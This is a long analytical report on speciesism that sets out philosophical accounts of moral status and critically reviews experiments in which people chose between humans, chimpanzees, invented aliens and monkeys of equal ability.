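# Species or Sentience: What Moral Concern Follows, What Should Ground It, and Who Gets Left Out

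## Species, sentience and moral status

Most people give humans moral priority over other animals. They eat pork but would recoil from eating human flesh, and they accept painful experiments on mice that they would not accept on people. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether this priority is justified, and psychologists have more recently begun to study where it comes from. Both face the question of whether humans come first because of what they can feel and think or because they are human.

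Suppose a research station is on fire with a woman and a chimpanzee inside, and a firefighter has time to save only one. Almost everyone will say the woman. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) open *Humans first*, a set of psychological experiments on this kind of preference, with a similar case in which the rescuer emerges holding a cat, a choice they say most people would find unintelligible. But it is hard to tell from people's answers why they would save the woman. She belongs to our species, but she also talks, plans for next year, knows right from wrong and probably has people who depend on her. She may feel fear and pain more keenly than the chimpanzee does, or the firefighter may believe that she does. Several of these differences could each produce the same choice on their own. As Caviola and colleagues point out, nearly all humans differ from nearly all existing animals in many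 respects at once, so a direct comparison cannot show which difference drives the preference.

The choice is also weaker evidence about moral rank than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a stronger reason to save one being does not by itself show that this being has a higher status. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think that death is a far smaller loss to most animals than to an ordinary adult human. Someone who agrees has a strong reason to save the woman, because she has more to lose, but need not rank her above the chimpanzee. (McMahan does rank humans higher, but on other grounds.) Similarly, a father who saves his own daughter before a stranger's does not think that the stranger's daughter matters less.

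### Mattering, feeling and thinking

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Some psychologists call this "moral standing". Someone who burns a painting may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the painting. *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, gives three conditions for moral status: the being has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Paintings and cars fail the first condition, because nothing can go well or badly for them.

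Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, and they call the highest degree full moral status. A being with full moral status has very strong moral protection against being killed, experimented on or made to suffer by others. Ordinarily, nobody may kill such a being even to save several others like it, and a killer's pleasure in the act does not count as a reason at all. Some philosophers add a strong claim to aid and fair treatment. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare that results, have a simpler account, in which a being counts if its welfare is included in that total.

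Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jones (2022), in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, gives pain, pleasure, anxiety and fear as examples. Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word "speciesism", worries that "sentient" may cover only the senses and leave out thoughts and emotions. In *Speciesism and Painism* (2023), he prefers "painient" for a being that can suffer in any way. This report uses "sentience", the more common term, in the sense defined above.

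Cognitive capacity is what a being can do with its mind. Jones lists learning, memory, language, working out what others think, and metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. Planning and self-awareness also count. Cognitive capacity can vary while sentience stays the same. A person with advanced dementia may lose most of these abilities and still feel terror, and it would be rash to assume that losing them makes the terror milder.

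The word "person" causes more trouble because philosophers use it in two ways. It can mean a being with full moral status, or a being with the advanced capacities (self-awareness, reason, autonomous judgment) that give it that status on a view usually traced to Kant. Lawyers also use the word for anyone or anything that can hold legal rights. In the capacity sense, a being can be sentient without being a person. A mouse, for example, feels pain but does not deliberate about its principles. Few people are disturbed by the conclusion that a mouse is not a person, but the same reasoning implies that a newborn baby is not a person either.

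The commonsense view, as the *Grounds* entry calls it, is that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and most animals do not. This view implies that babies are persons in the sense of having that status, though not in the sense of having certain capacities, so its defenders must explain where the status comes from. The entry concludes that no existing theory has fully done so. Theories that base status on an individual's own attributes have the most difficulty, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, they are the main source of the claim that some human beings lack full moral status.

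### The word "speciesism"

One reply is that babies matter as they do because they are human. Ryder coined the word "speciesism" for that kind of thinking in 1970. Ryder was then a clinical psychologist at the Warneford Hospital in Oxford and thought of the word in the bath, according to Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*. It appeared in a privately printed leaflet of about 400 words, which Ryder (2020), in *Speciesism*, reproduces in part. The leaflet argues from Darwin that if all organisms lie on one physical continuum, they should also lie on one moral continuum. Ryder then asked whether, if a laboratory managed to mate a gorilla with a professor of biology, the hairy offspring would get a cage or a cradle.

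Singer, then a young Australian philosopher at Oxford, saw a later edition of the leaflet circulating in the colleges. In 1973 Singer reviewed *Animals, Men and Morals*, a collection to which Ryder had contributed a chapter on animal experiments, and invited Ryder to co-write a book. Ryder declined but gave Singer research material. Singer's book, *Animal Liberation* (1975), became a founding text of the animal movement and introduced the word "speciesism" to a wide public. The word entered the *Oxford English Dictionary* in 1986.

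Ryder and Singer meant slightly different things by "speciesism". Fjellstrom (2002), in *Specifying Speciesism*, observes that Ryder meant a kind of behaviour, discrimination against animals, while Singer meant an attitude. Singer's own definition also changed. In 1975 he called speciesism "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. In a text from 1990 he called it the "view" that species membership is in itself a reason to give one being's interests more weight. Albersmeier (2021), in *Speciesism and Speciescentrism*, rightly emphasises this change, since a prejudice is wrong by definition but a view may be true. In his latest definition, in Singer (2023), *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of the opening of *Animal Liberation Now*, he again calls speciesism a prejudice and adds that it operates solely on the basis of species membership. Singer also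 recognises a secondary form, in which people give more weight to the interests of dogs than to the similar interests of pigs.

So should wrongness be part of the definition? Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, has given the fullest argument that it should. Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, compares three candidates. All of them describe unjustified worse consideration or treatment of those who do not count as members of some favoured species. They differ over the reasons that the discriminator may have:

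- On the widest definition, any reason will do.
- A narrower one leaves out cases where the discriminator appeals to the victim's individual capacities.
- The narrowest covers only discrimination on the basis of species membership alone.

Horta concedes that there is a sound argument for the narrowest definition of speciesism but chooses the widest, because it matches how people use the word "racism". A Klansman who looks down on black people because he thinks their culture is less developed is a racist, whatever he says about skin colour. He would not count as one if racism required hostility to race as such, with no further reason. Horta sees no grounds for excluding speciesists in the same way.

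On Horta's definition, speciesism is always unjustified. If giving humans priority were justified, it would not be speciesism, just as it is not sexist to reserve gynaecological care for women. People can therefore share this definition and still disagree about whether anyone is a speciesist. The definition is coherent, but it makes some familiar positions awkward to state. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments, wrote in 1986 that speciesism is "essential for right conduct". Under Horta's definition, he was praising something unjustified. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) uses a neutral wording to avoid ruling out in advance that speciesism could be morally justified.

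As a compromise, Albersmeier would keep "speciesism" for the wrong and use "speciescentrism" for the bare position that species matters. Faria, a philosopher at the Complutense University of Madrid, also reserves "speciesism" for unjustified cases. Albersmeier worries that a neutral "speciesism", like a neutral "racism", would take away the word people need to name an injustice. That is a real drawback, but the neutral use is much better suited to an inquiry into what moves people, because an experiment can show whether people give weight to species but not whether that weight is unjustified. Horta's wide definition would also apply the same label to someone who favours humans for their powers of reason and someone who favours them for being human, when the whole difficulty is to tell those two apart.

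From here on, then, speciesism means giving moral weight to species membership as such, and the word leaves open whether doing so is wrong. Moral anthropocentrism is the broader view that humans should have moral priority, whatever the reason. (Hopster uses the term more strictly, for the view that only humans and their interests matter directly.)

Speciesism in this sense concerns how much weight animals are given, which is a separate matter from whether they are treated alike. Mary Midgley, a British philosopher, objected that one must know an animal's species to know what it needs, whereas one never needs to know a human's race. Horta replies that two patients with equally grave illnesses, one of the liver and one of the heart, have an equal claim on a doctor but need different drugs. A person can also be speciesist without having a theory of moral status. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a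 Speciesist World, Really*, imagines Buck, a white man who treats white people better out of disrespect for black people and has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is still a racist, and someone could be a speciesist in the same way. Asking people whether humans have a higher status will therefore miss some speciesism.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Return to the fire. Four explanations of the firefighter's choice are worth separating, and the last three come from Caviola and colleagues.

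The sentience hypothesis holds that people care about a being to the extent that they think it can feel. The cognitive capacity hypothesis holds that they care about it to the extent that it can reason, plan, speak and so on. According to the typical capacity hypothesis, people's concern depends on the capacities normal for a being's species rather than on its own, so a baby or a severely impaired adult gets the concern appropriate to a species whose members usually reason well. The species hypothesis holds that people give more concern to humans because they are human, regardless of individual or typical capacities.

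The table compares four individuals, all equally able to feel pain, and gives the relative concern that each hypothesis predicts for them.

| | Reasons like an ordinary adult human | Reasons like an ordinary chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Sentience: same. Cognitive capacity: more. Typical capacity: more. Species: more. | Sentience: same. Cognitive capacity: less. Typical capacity: more. Species: more. |
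| Chimpanzee | Sentience: same. Cognitive capacity: more. Typical capacity: less. Species: less. | Sentience: same. Cognitive capacity: less. Typical capacity: less. Species: less. |

The burning research station case compares the top left cell with the bottom right, and three of the four hypotheses predict that the firefighter will save the human. The sentience hypothesis also predicts this if the firefighter believes that chimpanzees feel less than humans. The hypotheses disagree about cases that involve the other two cells. If a human and a chimpanzee both reason at the chimpanzee's level, the cognitive capacity hypothesis predicts that people will be indifferent, while the typical capacity and species hypotheses predict that they will choose the human. If the chimpanzee is cleverer than the human, the cognitive capacity hypothesis predicts that people will choose the chimpanzee.

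Comparisons among real species cannot separate the effect of species from that of typical capacity, because humans are the only species on Earth whose ordinary members reason as humans do. Separating them requires a comparison with an invented species, such as extraterrestrials who are normally as intelligent as people. These beings should get the same concern as humans if typical capacity is what counts, but not if species is. Caviola and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison and found that species mattered most, though individual capacity also mattered.

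The hypotheses' predictions are easiest to tell apart when the choice is about sparing someone pain. When lives are at stake, a person who cares only about sentience might still favour the better reasoner because, as Singer and McMahan argue, such a being loses more by dying. That choice would match the prediction of the cognitive capacity hypothesis. A person may also combine hypotheses, giving some weight to species and some to intelligence.

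It is also unclear what "human" means in the species hypothesis. Jaquet discusses the philosopher Travis Timmerman's case of Anomaly, a baby born to human parents with a mutation so large that she is not human on a genetic definition of species. She looks like any other baby and will never have greater cognitive capacity than an average dog. Timmerman expects that people who call themselves speciesists would drop their view on meeting such a case, since they would not want to rank Anomaly lower. Jaquet expects them to insist that Anomaly is obviously human and that the genetic definition does not capture what they mean by the word. Jaquet's guess seems more plausible. If so, the species hypothesis is about the everyday category of human beings, and a biologist's classification need not change anyone's concern.

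### What people do and what they should do

Each of the four hypotheses has a counterpart in ethics, the claim that sentience, cognitive capacity, typical capacity or species is what ought to matter. The psychological and ethical claims are easy to confuse. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola calls the psychological findings "purely descriptive" and treats their moral implications as a separate question. Singer draws the same distinction when discussing the philosopher Stanley Benn, who argued that we should treat beings according to what is normal for their species. Singer does not share this view and reports that typical capacity had no significant effect on the answers of Caviola's participants, but grants that this does not refute Benn, whose claim was about what should count. Psychology and ethics still bear on each other. Evidence about what moves people can weaken a moral view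 by tracing it to something its own defenders think irrelevant, and psychologists can use moral argument to decide which of the many differences between a woman and a chimpanzee are worth testing separately.

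## Rescue choices between humans and equally capable animals

People might save the woman in the burning research station for her abilities or because she is human. To find out which, psychologists have to offer them a choice between a human and an animal with the same abilities. Such pairs are hard to find in real life, so Caviola and colleagues described imaginary ones. In three of their studies, Americans recruited online chose which one of two individuals to help. Studies 1a and 1b compared humans with chimpanzees, and Study 2 introduced an invented species from another planet.

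### Chimpanzees and humans with the same abilities

Study 1a began with 296 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first read a short text about research showing that some chimpanzees have much greater mental capacities than scientists once assumed. They then read about scientists who had brought together chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans to study how they solve puzzles. Some individuals of each species had "lower mental capacity". They communicated only in a rudimentary way, were not self-aware, could not plan ahead or judge right from wrong, and acted mainly on impulse and instinct. Others had "higher mental capacity", with some language, some self-awareness, a basic sense of right and wrong and the ability to make simple plans, but they were still below the level of an ordinary adult human.

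The researchers stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had "the exact same mental capacities". They also told participants that all individuals, whatever their species or level, were equally capable of experiencing pain and suffering. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate each kind of individual's mental capacity and capacity to feel pain. The researchers removed 41 people who had rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities at least five points below those of the matching humans, and a few others who failed other checks, which left 250.

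Each participant answered six dilemmas in random order. In each, two individuals had a lethal, non-contagious disease, and there was medicine for only one. Participants judged which one you should save "from an ethical perspective" on a seven-point scale that ran from "definitely" one individual to "definitely" the other, with the midpoint meaning that saving either was equally right. The researchers counted any answer on one side of the midpoint, however slight, as giving priority to the individual on that side.

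When both individuals had the higher level of capacity, 78.0% of participants put the human first, 18.8% chose the midpoint and 3.2% put the chimpanzee first. The figures were almost the same when both had the lower level. When the chimpanzee had the higher level (some language and the ability to plan) and the human had the lower one (no self-awareness and a life lived mostly by instinct), 66.0% still put the human first and only 13.6% put the chimpanzee first.

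The cognitive capacity hypothesis predicts that people will be indifferent between equals and prefer to save the abler chimpanzee, which fits these answers badly. About a fifth of participants were indifferent between equals, and fewer than one in seven saved the abler chimpanzee. Capacity still made some difference, since the share putting the human first rose from 78.0% to 85.6% when the human had the higher level and the chimpanzee the lower.

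### Chimpanzees as clever as people, or cleverer

None of the individuals in Study 1a could reason as well as an ordinary adult, so a follower of Kant could reply that none of them had reached the threshold for full moral status. Study 1b therefore included chimpanzees with human-level and above-human capacities. Participants read about research that aims to radically enhance human cognition, and about the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees. The individuals in the dilemmas had low (animal-level), high (human-level) or extraordinary (above-human) capacities.

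Of 308 people recruited, 253 passed the checks. Each answered fifteen dilemmas, nine of them between a human and a chimpanzee. The researchers averaged each person's answers within three groups, depending on whether the human was more capable, the two were equally capable, or the chimpanzee was more capable. The table shows the results next to those of Study 1a.

| Who is abler | Human first | Equally right | Chimpanzee first |
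|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a: human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Study 1a: equal, both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Study 1a: equal, both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Study 1a: chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Study 1b: human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Study 1b: equal | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Study 1b: chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In the last row, where the chimpanzee was abler, a thin majority still put the human first (53.3%, about 135 people against 118). If people in general were evenly split, a sample of this size would produce a gap at least that wide 29% of the time. The average answer, however, leaned clearly towards the human, at 3.26 on a scale where 1 means definitely the human and 4 is the midpoint. The paper's discussion section mistakenly attributes the 53.3% to the chimpanzee, but the results table and the statistical test both give that share to the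 human.

Caviola and colleagues conclude from the two studies that species membership "trumps" capacity. That describes Study 1a well but is a little too strong for Study 1b, where nearly half of the participants did not put the human first when the chimpanzee was more capable, and almost three in ten put the chimpanzee first. Still, people who followed capacity alone would hardly ever have chosen the human in those dilemmas. They would also have been indifferent when the human and chimpanzee were equally capable, but only 26.9% of participants were, and 70.0% put the human first.

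The bottom row also pools choices between an ordinary adult and a chimpanzee of extraordinary intelligence with choices between severely impaired humans and chimpanzees at or above human level. These choices are very different, and the published averages do not show whether people treated them alike.

### What a species is normally like

The typical capacity hypothesis could still explain nearly all of this, since it predicts that people will prioritize an impaired human over even a highly intelligent chimpanzee. As far as Caviola and colleagues knew, Study 2 was the first test of the hypothesis.

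For the test the researchers invented extraterrestrials called Atlans, on the assumption that people would find a clever alien species more credible than a clever species of animal. They recruited 614 people, of whom 559 passed a comprehension check, and each participant read about only one kind of non-human:

- In one group, typical Atlans had advanced thoughts, complex language, culture and politics, as humans do. A few were severely mentally disabled and had abilities like a typical monkey's.
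- In another group, typical Atlans had basic abilities, and a few special ones had advanced abilities.
- The remaining group read about monkeys, most with basic abilities and a few with advanced ones.

For some participants, an Atlan with basic abilities was therefore a disabled member of a clever species, and for others it was an ordinary member of a simple species. If concern depends on the capacity that is typical of a species, the disabled Atlan should receive much more concern than the ordinary one.

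The question was broader than in the chimpanzee studies. Participants read that we sometimes have to choose whose life to save, whose illness to treat or whose pain to relieve, and were then asked which of two individuals they should help. The midpoint of the scale was now "flip a coin to decide". Averaged over the four dilemmas between a human and a non-human, 55.1% put humans before the typically advanced Atlans, 36.4% flipped a coin and 8.6% put the Atlans first. The share who put humans first was 60.2% against typically basic Atlans and 85.3% against monkeys.

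The 55.1% share is not enough to refute the typical capacity hypothesis, which implies equal concern for a species as clever as ours. The share was not reliably above half and, more importantly, someone could regard Atlans as full equals and still help a human first out of loyalty.

The comparison between the two Atlan groups avoids this difficulty, since loyalty to humans should affect both groups equally and only the norm of the species differs. The gap between 55.1% and 60.2% was not statistically significant, nor was the gap in any single dilemma. When a human and an Atlan both had basic abilities, the average answer was 3.02 if the Atlan was a disabled member of a clever species and 2.77 if it was an ordinary member of a simple one. Under the typical capacity hypothesis, the disabled Atlan and the disabled human have the same claim, so the answer should have been close to 4.

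The monkeys make matters worse for the hypothesis. The typical monkey and the typical basic Atlan had similar abilities, yet the share of people who put humans first was 25 percentage points higher against monkeys. Whatever produced that gap, it was not the normal capacity of the species. (Caviola and colleagues went on to test whether it comes from a bias against animals in particular.)

They write that their findings "rule out" the typical capacity hypothesis, but that claim may be too strong. In all four dilemmas between a human and an Atlan, the averages differed in the direction the hypothesis predicts, by 0.15 to 0.30 points on the seven-point scale. With fewer than 190 people in each group, the study could easily miss a real effect of that size. So the results are strong evidence that typical capacity isn't the main reason people put humans first, but it could still be a minor one.

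The preference for humans disappeared in only one comparison, also in Study 2. When a human with basic abilities faced an Atlan with advanced ones, the average answer was 4.03 for Atlans of a clever species, almost exactly neutral, and 3.88 for Atlans of a simple one. Against a monkey with advanced abilities, people still favoured the human, with an average of 2.80. Being human therefore counted about as much as a large advantage in intelligence when the rival was an alien, and considerably more when it was a monkey.

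### Intelligence within a species

Some dilemmas asked participants to choose between two members of the same species. In Study 1a, 32.4% of participants would save the abler of two humans, and 67.2% thought it equally right to save either. For two chimpanzees, 48.0% would save the abler one. The wider range of abilities in Study 1b raised the share who would save the abler one to 51.4% for humans and 61.7% for chimpanzees. In Study 2, ability also mattered more in choices between two Atlans or two monkeys than between two humans.

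Half of the participants in Study 1b gave priority to the cleverer human. This does not fit the commonsense view that all humans have the same full moral status, unless these participants were thinking about how much each person would lose by dying. It is also evidence against a pure version of the species hypothesis, on which two humans have an equal claim regardless of how well they think.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that giving ability more weight among chimpanzees than among humans may itself be a form of speciesism, since people judge animals by intelligence and largely exempt humans. As some evidence for this, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about speciesist attitudes were more inclined to save the abler of two chimpanzees, but no more inclined to save the abler of two humans.

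Another possible explanation, which Caviola and colleagues concede, is that participants gave answers they thought socially desirable. Many people would be ashamed to say that a disabled person should die so that a less disabled one can live, but would feel no such shame about chimpanzees. If participants did answer this way, they give intelligence more weight among humans than their answers suggest, and the double standard is smaller. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, and both may be.

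In the descriptions for Study 1a, only individuals with the higher level of mental capacity could feel grief and guilt. Grief feels bad, so on the definitions used here the two levels differed in sentience as well as in cognitive capacity, even though the instructions made the capacity for pain and suffering equal. Some people who favoured the abler chimpanzee may have been responding to its richer emotional life. This does not affect the matched pairs, where the human and the chimpanzee had the same emotions.

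### Did participants accept the descriptions?

Everything so far depends on participants believing the descriptions. A participant who reads that a chimpanzee and an impaired human have exactly the same mental capacities may still think the human is more capable. Choosing to save the human would then be consistent with the cognitive capacity hypothesis.

The sliders in Study 1a were meant to identify such people, and excluding 41 of them invites two opposite objections. It may have removed participants whose judgments really did follow perceived capacity, or it may have removed the worst speciesists, since people sometimes underrate an animal's mind to feel better about valuing it less. Caviola and colleagues had the second possibility in mind, and wanted to know what people do when they see no difference in capacity, without that kind of motivated reasoning. The pattern of results was the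 same when they included everyone.

The sliders are a limited check, though, because participants moved them just after reading what the capacities were. A matching pair of ratings may show only that someone had read the instructions. Study 2 lacked this check. It tested instead whether people understood what a typical member of the species was like, and the researchers admit that some participants may have had the wrong idea about particular individuals.

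A participant could also accept that two minds are equal overall but believe they differ in some ability that matters. Perhaps the human is better at moral judgment and the chimpanzee at practical reasoning. Caviola and colleagues think this unlikely, because the text described several abilities individually and used the words "exact same". They are probably right about most participants. They also stress that the equality was an artificial device for the experiment, and that they do not believe any cognitively impaired human has exactly the mental capacities of a non-human.

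A more serious worry is that humans and chimpanzees also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the mind. Humans usually live longer, so a human who gets the medicine may gain more years. A human is also more likely to have relatives who will grieve or who have a special claim on the rescuer's help. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons of this kind for saving a human that need not be speciesist, including longer life and duties to dependents. The list concerns a different set of dilemmas, in which boats full of humans or animals are sinking, but longer life and grieving relatives are just as relevant to the dilemmas with a fatal disease. None of the instructions in Study 1a made lifespan or family ties equal, so "species" in these results means species together with whatever else participants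 associated with it, apart from the abilities in the descriptions.

The same paper includes a rough check of whether the wording of the questions pushes people towards choosing the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave the six dilemmas from Study 1a to eight large language models, fifty times each. All eight chose the midpoint when the human and the chimpanzee were equal in capacity, and six chose the chimpanzee when it was more capable. So the wording does not force every respondent to prefer the human. However, Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that the models may have given weight to cognitive capacity because the text made it prominent. The same could be true of people. If so, the studies exaggerate how much ordinary people care about intelligence, which makes it more notable that they still preferred humans.

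The samples are a weakness that rewording would not fix. All the participants were Americans working on Mechanical Turk, and the researchers admitted only people with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 96%. Such people are experienced at following instructions, which helps with odd scenarios, but they are not a cross-section of any country. The broad preference for humans is not confined to them. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) cite the Moral Machine experiment, in which adults from 233 countries and territories decided whom a self-driving car should kill and favoured humans over other animals. But that experiment compared ordinary humans with ordinary animals, so it cannot show whether people elsewhere would favour a human over an equally capable chimpanzee.

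The scenarios are strange, but Caviola and colleagues point out that most people have encountered clever apes and aliens in films and novels, often in stories that involve a moral choice. They also note that Study 1a, the most realistic of the three, gave much the same result as Study 1b. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not show that anyone would act on these answers in a real emergency.

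### The objection to forced choices

Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* that rescue dilemmas are a poor measure of speciesism. When people must save either a human or an animal, either choice favours one species, so every answer is "speciesist" by default. In ordinary life, they add, people can usually care about both. The researchers would replace or supplement such dilemmas with measures that let people express concern for several beings at once or explain their choices.

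The main criticism does not hold for these three studies, because participants did not have to pick a side. They could answer that saving either was equally right, or that they should flip a coin. About a fifth did so in the matched pairs of Study 1a, 26.9% in those of Study 1b, and about a third in the choices involving the Atlans. Most participants did not choose this non-speciesist answer.

A dilemma without a middle option would be more informative than Schenk and colleagues allow. People with no preference would have to choose somebody, but across hundreds of them the choices should split roughly evenly between the species, so a result of 78% to 22% would need explaining. The middle option is still valuable because some people may break a tie in favour of humans without believing that humans matter more.

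Other parts of the objection are harder to answer. Schenk and colleagues observe that a rescue choice can reflect usefulness as well as moral worth, as when someone saves a pig because it is good to eat. That reason doesn't apply to chimpanzees, but a participant might save a human for what that person could do for others. The researchers did not ask people to explain their choices, so they cannot rule out that participants considered usefulness, longer life or grieving relatives.

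A rescue choice also shows whose life someone gives priority, but not by how much. Someone who thinks a chimpanzee's life is worth nine-tenths of a human's should save the human every time, and so should someone who thinks it is worth nothing. The seven-point scale does not help much, because it measures how definite people are about whom to save, and they can be quite definite about a small difference. To measure the size of the difference, researchers have to vary how many individuals are on each side, as later experiments with sinking boats do. Jotautaitė and colleagues argue that forced trade-offs reveal patterns of decision that otherwise stay hidden, but acknowledge that some ethical traditions, such as care ethics and theories of rights, would reject the whole set-up as a misdescription of moral decisions. Both points seem right, but the objection does not make the dilemmas useless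 for learning whether species affects priority.

### Sentience stayed the same

None of these studies varied how sentient the individuals were. In Study 1a, the researchers told participants that all the individuals could suffer equally. Some participants still rated the chimpanzees' capacity to suffer lower than the humans'. The main analysis included these participants, but also excluding them did not change the pattern. The published descriptions of Studies 1b and 2 mention no instruction about suffering.

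The results therefore show that equal sentience is not enough for equal priority. They cannot show how much sentience matters, because the experiments did not vary it. All the figures above are consistent with people caring far less about a human who felt nothing, or far more about a chimpanzee in agony.

The choice of a deadly disease adds to the problem, because people may weigh death and pain differently. According to *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025), people often treat the preservation of human life as sacred, and this principle guides debates about abortion, war and capital punishment. Someone who thinks this way might always save the human's life but, when nobody's life is in danger, give painkillers to whichever individual is in more pain. Study 2 combined saving lives, treating illness and relieving pain in a single question, so there is no separate answer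 about pain.

An experiment that did vary sentience, reported in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022), gives some idea of what might happen. In it, 203 people considered a dilemma in which researchers developing a vaccine must infect ten healthy individuals, who will die, to save a hundred others of the same kind. One group read about puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain, and the other about patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the capacity to feel either. Participants judged it more wrong to sacrifice the patients than the puppies (average ratings of 3.10 and 3.80, where lower numbers mean more wrong), even though they believed that the puppies could suffer more.

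If people's concern followed sentience alone, they should have protected the puppies more strongly. But saving a hundred puppies prevents a great loss, whereas on a view that counts only feelings, saving a hundred patients who will never feel anything achieves nothing. Some participants may have rated sacrificing the patients as worse partly because they saw less to gain from it. Kahane and Caviola also found that people tended to object more strongly to harming an animal the more they thought it could suffer, though this effect was too small to explain the whole difference between humans and animals.

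## Loyalty to one's own species, human rank and the label "animal"

Most participants in the rescue experiments put a human before an equally capable chimpanzee, and they may have done so for any of several reasons. They may have been loyal to their own species, and would expect a chimpanzee to be just as loyal to chimpanzees. Caviola and colleagues call this view species-relativism and compare it to the attitude of an American who says "America first" and accepts that the French will say "France first". Participants may instead have held species-absolutism, the view that humans matter more from everyone's standpoint, so that even a chimpanzee ought to save the human. Or they may have been biased against whatever they class as an animal, which would count against a chimpanzee but not against an extraterrestrial.

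When the rescuer is human, loyalty to one's own species and a belief that humans rank higher lead to the same choice. Caviola and colleagues therefore changed the rescuer's species.

### When the rescuer is not human

Participants in Study 3a read about scientists studying how fairly clever chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of similar ability solve problems side by side. An accident locks some of the humans and some of the chimpanzees inside the facility, and only one individual can get food to them. One group of participants read that this rescuer was a human, and the other read that it was a chimpanzee. Both groups then judged whom the rescuer should feed.

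The final sample was 394 people. When the rescuer was human, 79% said it should feed the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees. The answers fit neither pure relativism, which would have favored the rescuer's own species equally in both groups, nor pure absolutism, which would have told the chimpanzee to feed the humans about as often as the human. Loyalty clearly mattered, since changing the rescuer from a human to a chimpanzee cut support for feeding the humans from 79% to 40%. But people expected less loyalty from the chimpanzee, by 19 points. On a seven-point scale that let participants call both choices equally right, their average answer for the chimpanzee was almost neutral.

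That 19-point gap may not be due to a belief that humans rank higher. Someone could think that chimpanzees have weaker duties to each other than humans do, even if, as the text stated, they have a basic sense of right and wrong. The question also seems to have confused people. The researchers excluded 109 of the 503 people they recruited, including some who thought they had to predict what the rescuer would do. That left 226 in the group with the human rescuer and only 168 in the other. Reassuringly, the pattern was the same when the researchers included everyone.

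Study 3b removed the doubt about whether chimpanzees are moral agents by making every individual as intelligent as an ordinary human. The rescuer was either a human or an Atlan, the invented extraterrestrial from Study 2, and the researchers added another alien species, the Bredlans. Each of the 214 participants judged three choices and could say the rescuer should flip a coin.

| Choice | Rescuer | Save the one named first | Flip a coin | Save the one named last |
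|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Human | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Human | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Atlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |

The most informative row has an Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan. The Atlan belongs to neither species, so it has no reason of loyalty to prefer either, and anyone who tells it to save the human must think that humans matter more in themselves (or at least matter more to Atlans). Only 18.2% of participants chose the human, and 10.0% chose the Bredlan. Strict absolutists would also tell the Atlan to save a human before one of its own kind, and 13.6% did. Loyalty was much more common. Between 40% and 56% of participants endorsed it whenever the rescuer's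 own species was involved.

Caviola and colleagues accept that only a minority leaned towards absolutism, and suggest that many of these people might not endorse it on reflection. They had expected religious participants to lean that way more than others, since several religions give humanity a special place, but found no connection. They also write that a coin flip was the most common answer in every dilemma, but this is true of only five of the six, the exception being a human choosing between a human and an Atlan.

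### Pets and strangers

If people favour their own species much as they favour their family, a closer tie, such as one to a family pet, should sometimes outweigh shared species. *An Empirical Study of Moral Intuitions* (Petrinovich and colleagues, 1993) is usually cited for the finding that people put family members before others. According to Caviola and colleagues, Topolski and colleagues (2013) found in *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* that a significant number of people would save their own pet before a foreign tourist.

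These people may not rank dogs as high as tourists; they may only feel that they owe more to the dog. But the finding is awkward for anyone who thinks that being human settles every such choice. For at least some people, a personal bond can evidently outweigh the priority they give to humans, at least when they are choosing whom to help.

### Monkeys, aliens and the word "animal"

In Study 2, people were much more willing to prioritize humans over monkeys than over Atlans of similar ability. Neither loyalty to one's own species nor human rank explains this, because both monkeys and Atlans are non-human. Caviola and colleagues suspected a bias against animals as such, which they call anti-animal species-absolutism, and designed Study 4 to test for it.

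The 249 participants read about either monkeys or Atlans. In both species, typical members had basic abilities and a few special ones had advanced abilities. Some participants chose whether to help a human or a non-human with the same abilities. Others were asked whether they would harm the non-human if that were the only way to help the human. When choosing whom to help, 81.8% chose the human over the monkey and 63.3% chose the human over the Atlan. When helping the human required harm, 57% would harm the monkey and 35.1% would harm the Atlan.

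Participants then rated the typical member of the species. On a scale where a typical human's mental capacities scored 100, they gave Atlans 43 and monkeys 40. They also rated the two about equally similar to humans (45 and 46), and neither difference was significant. But when asked how far each was an animal, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave monkeys 6.50 and Atlans 4.28. So people treated the two species differently despite rating them alike in mental capacities and similarity to humans, and the remaining difference was how much of an animal each one seemed.

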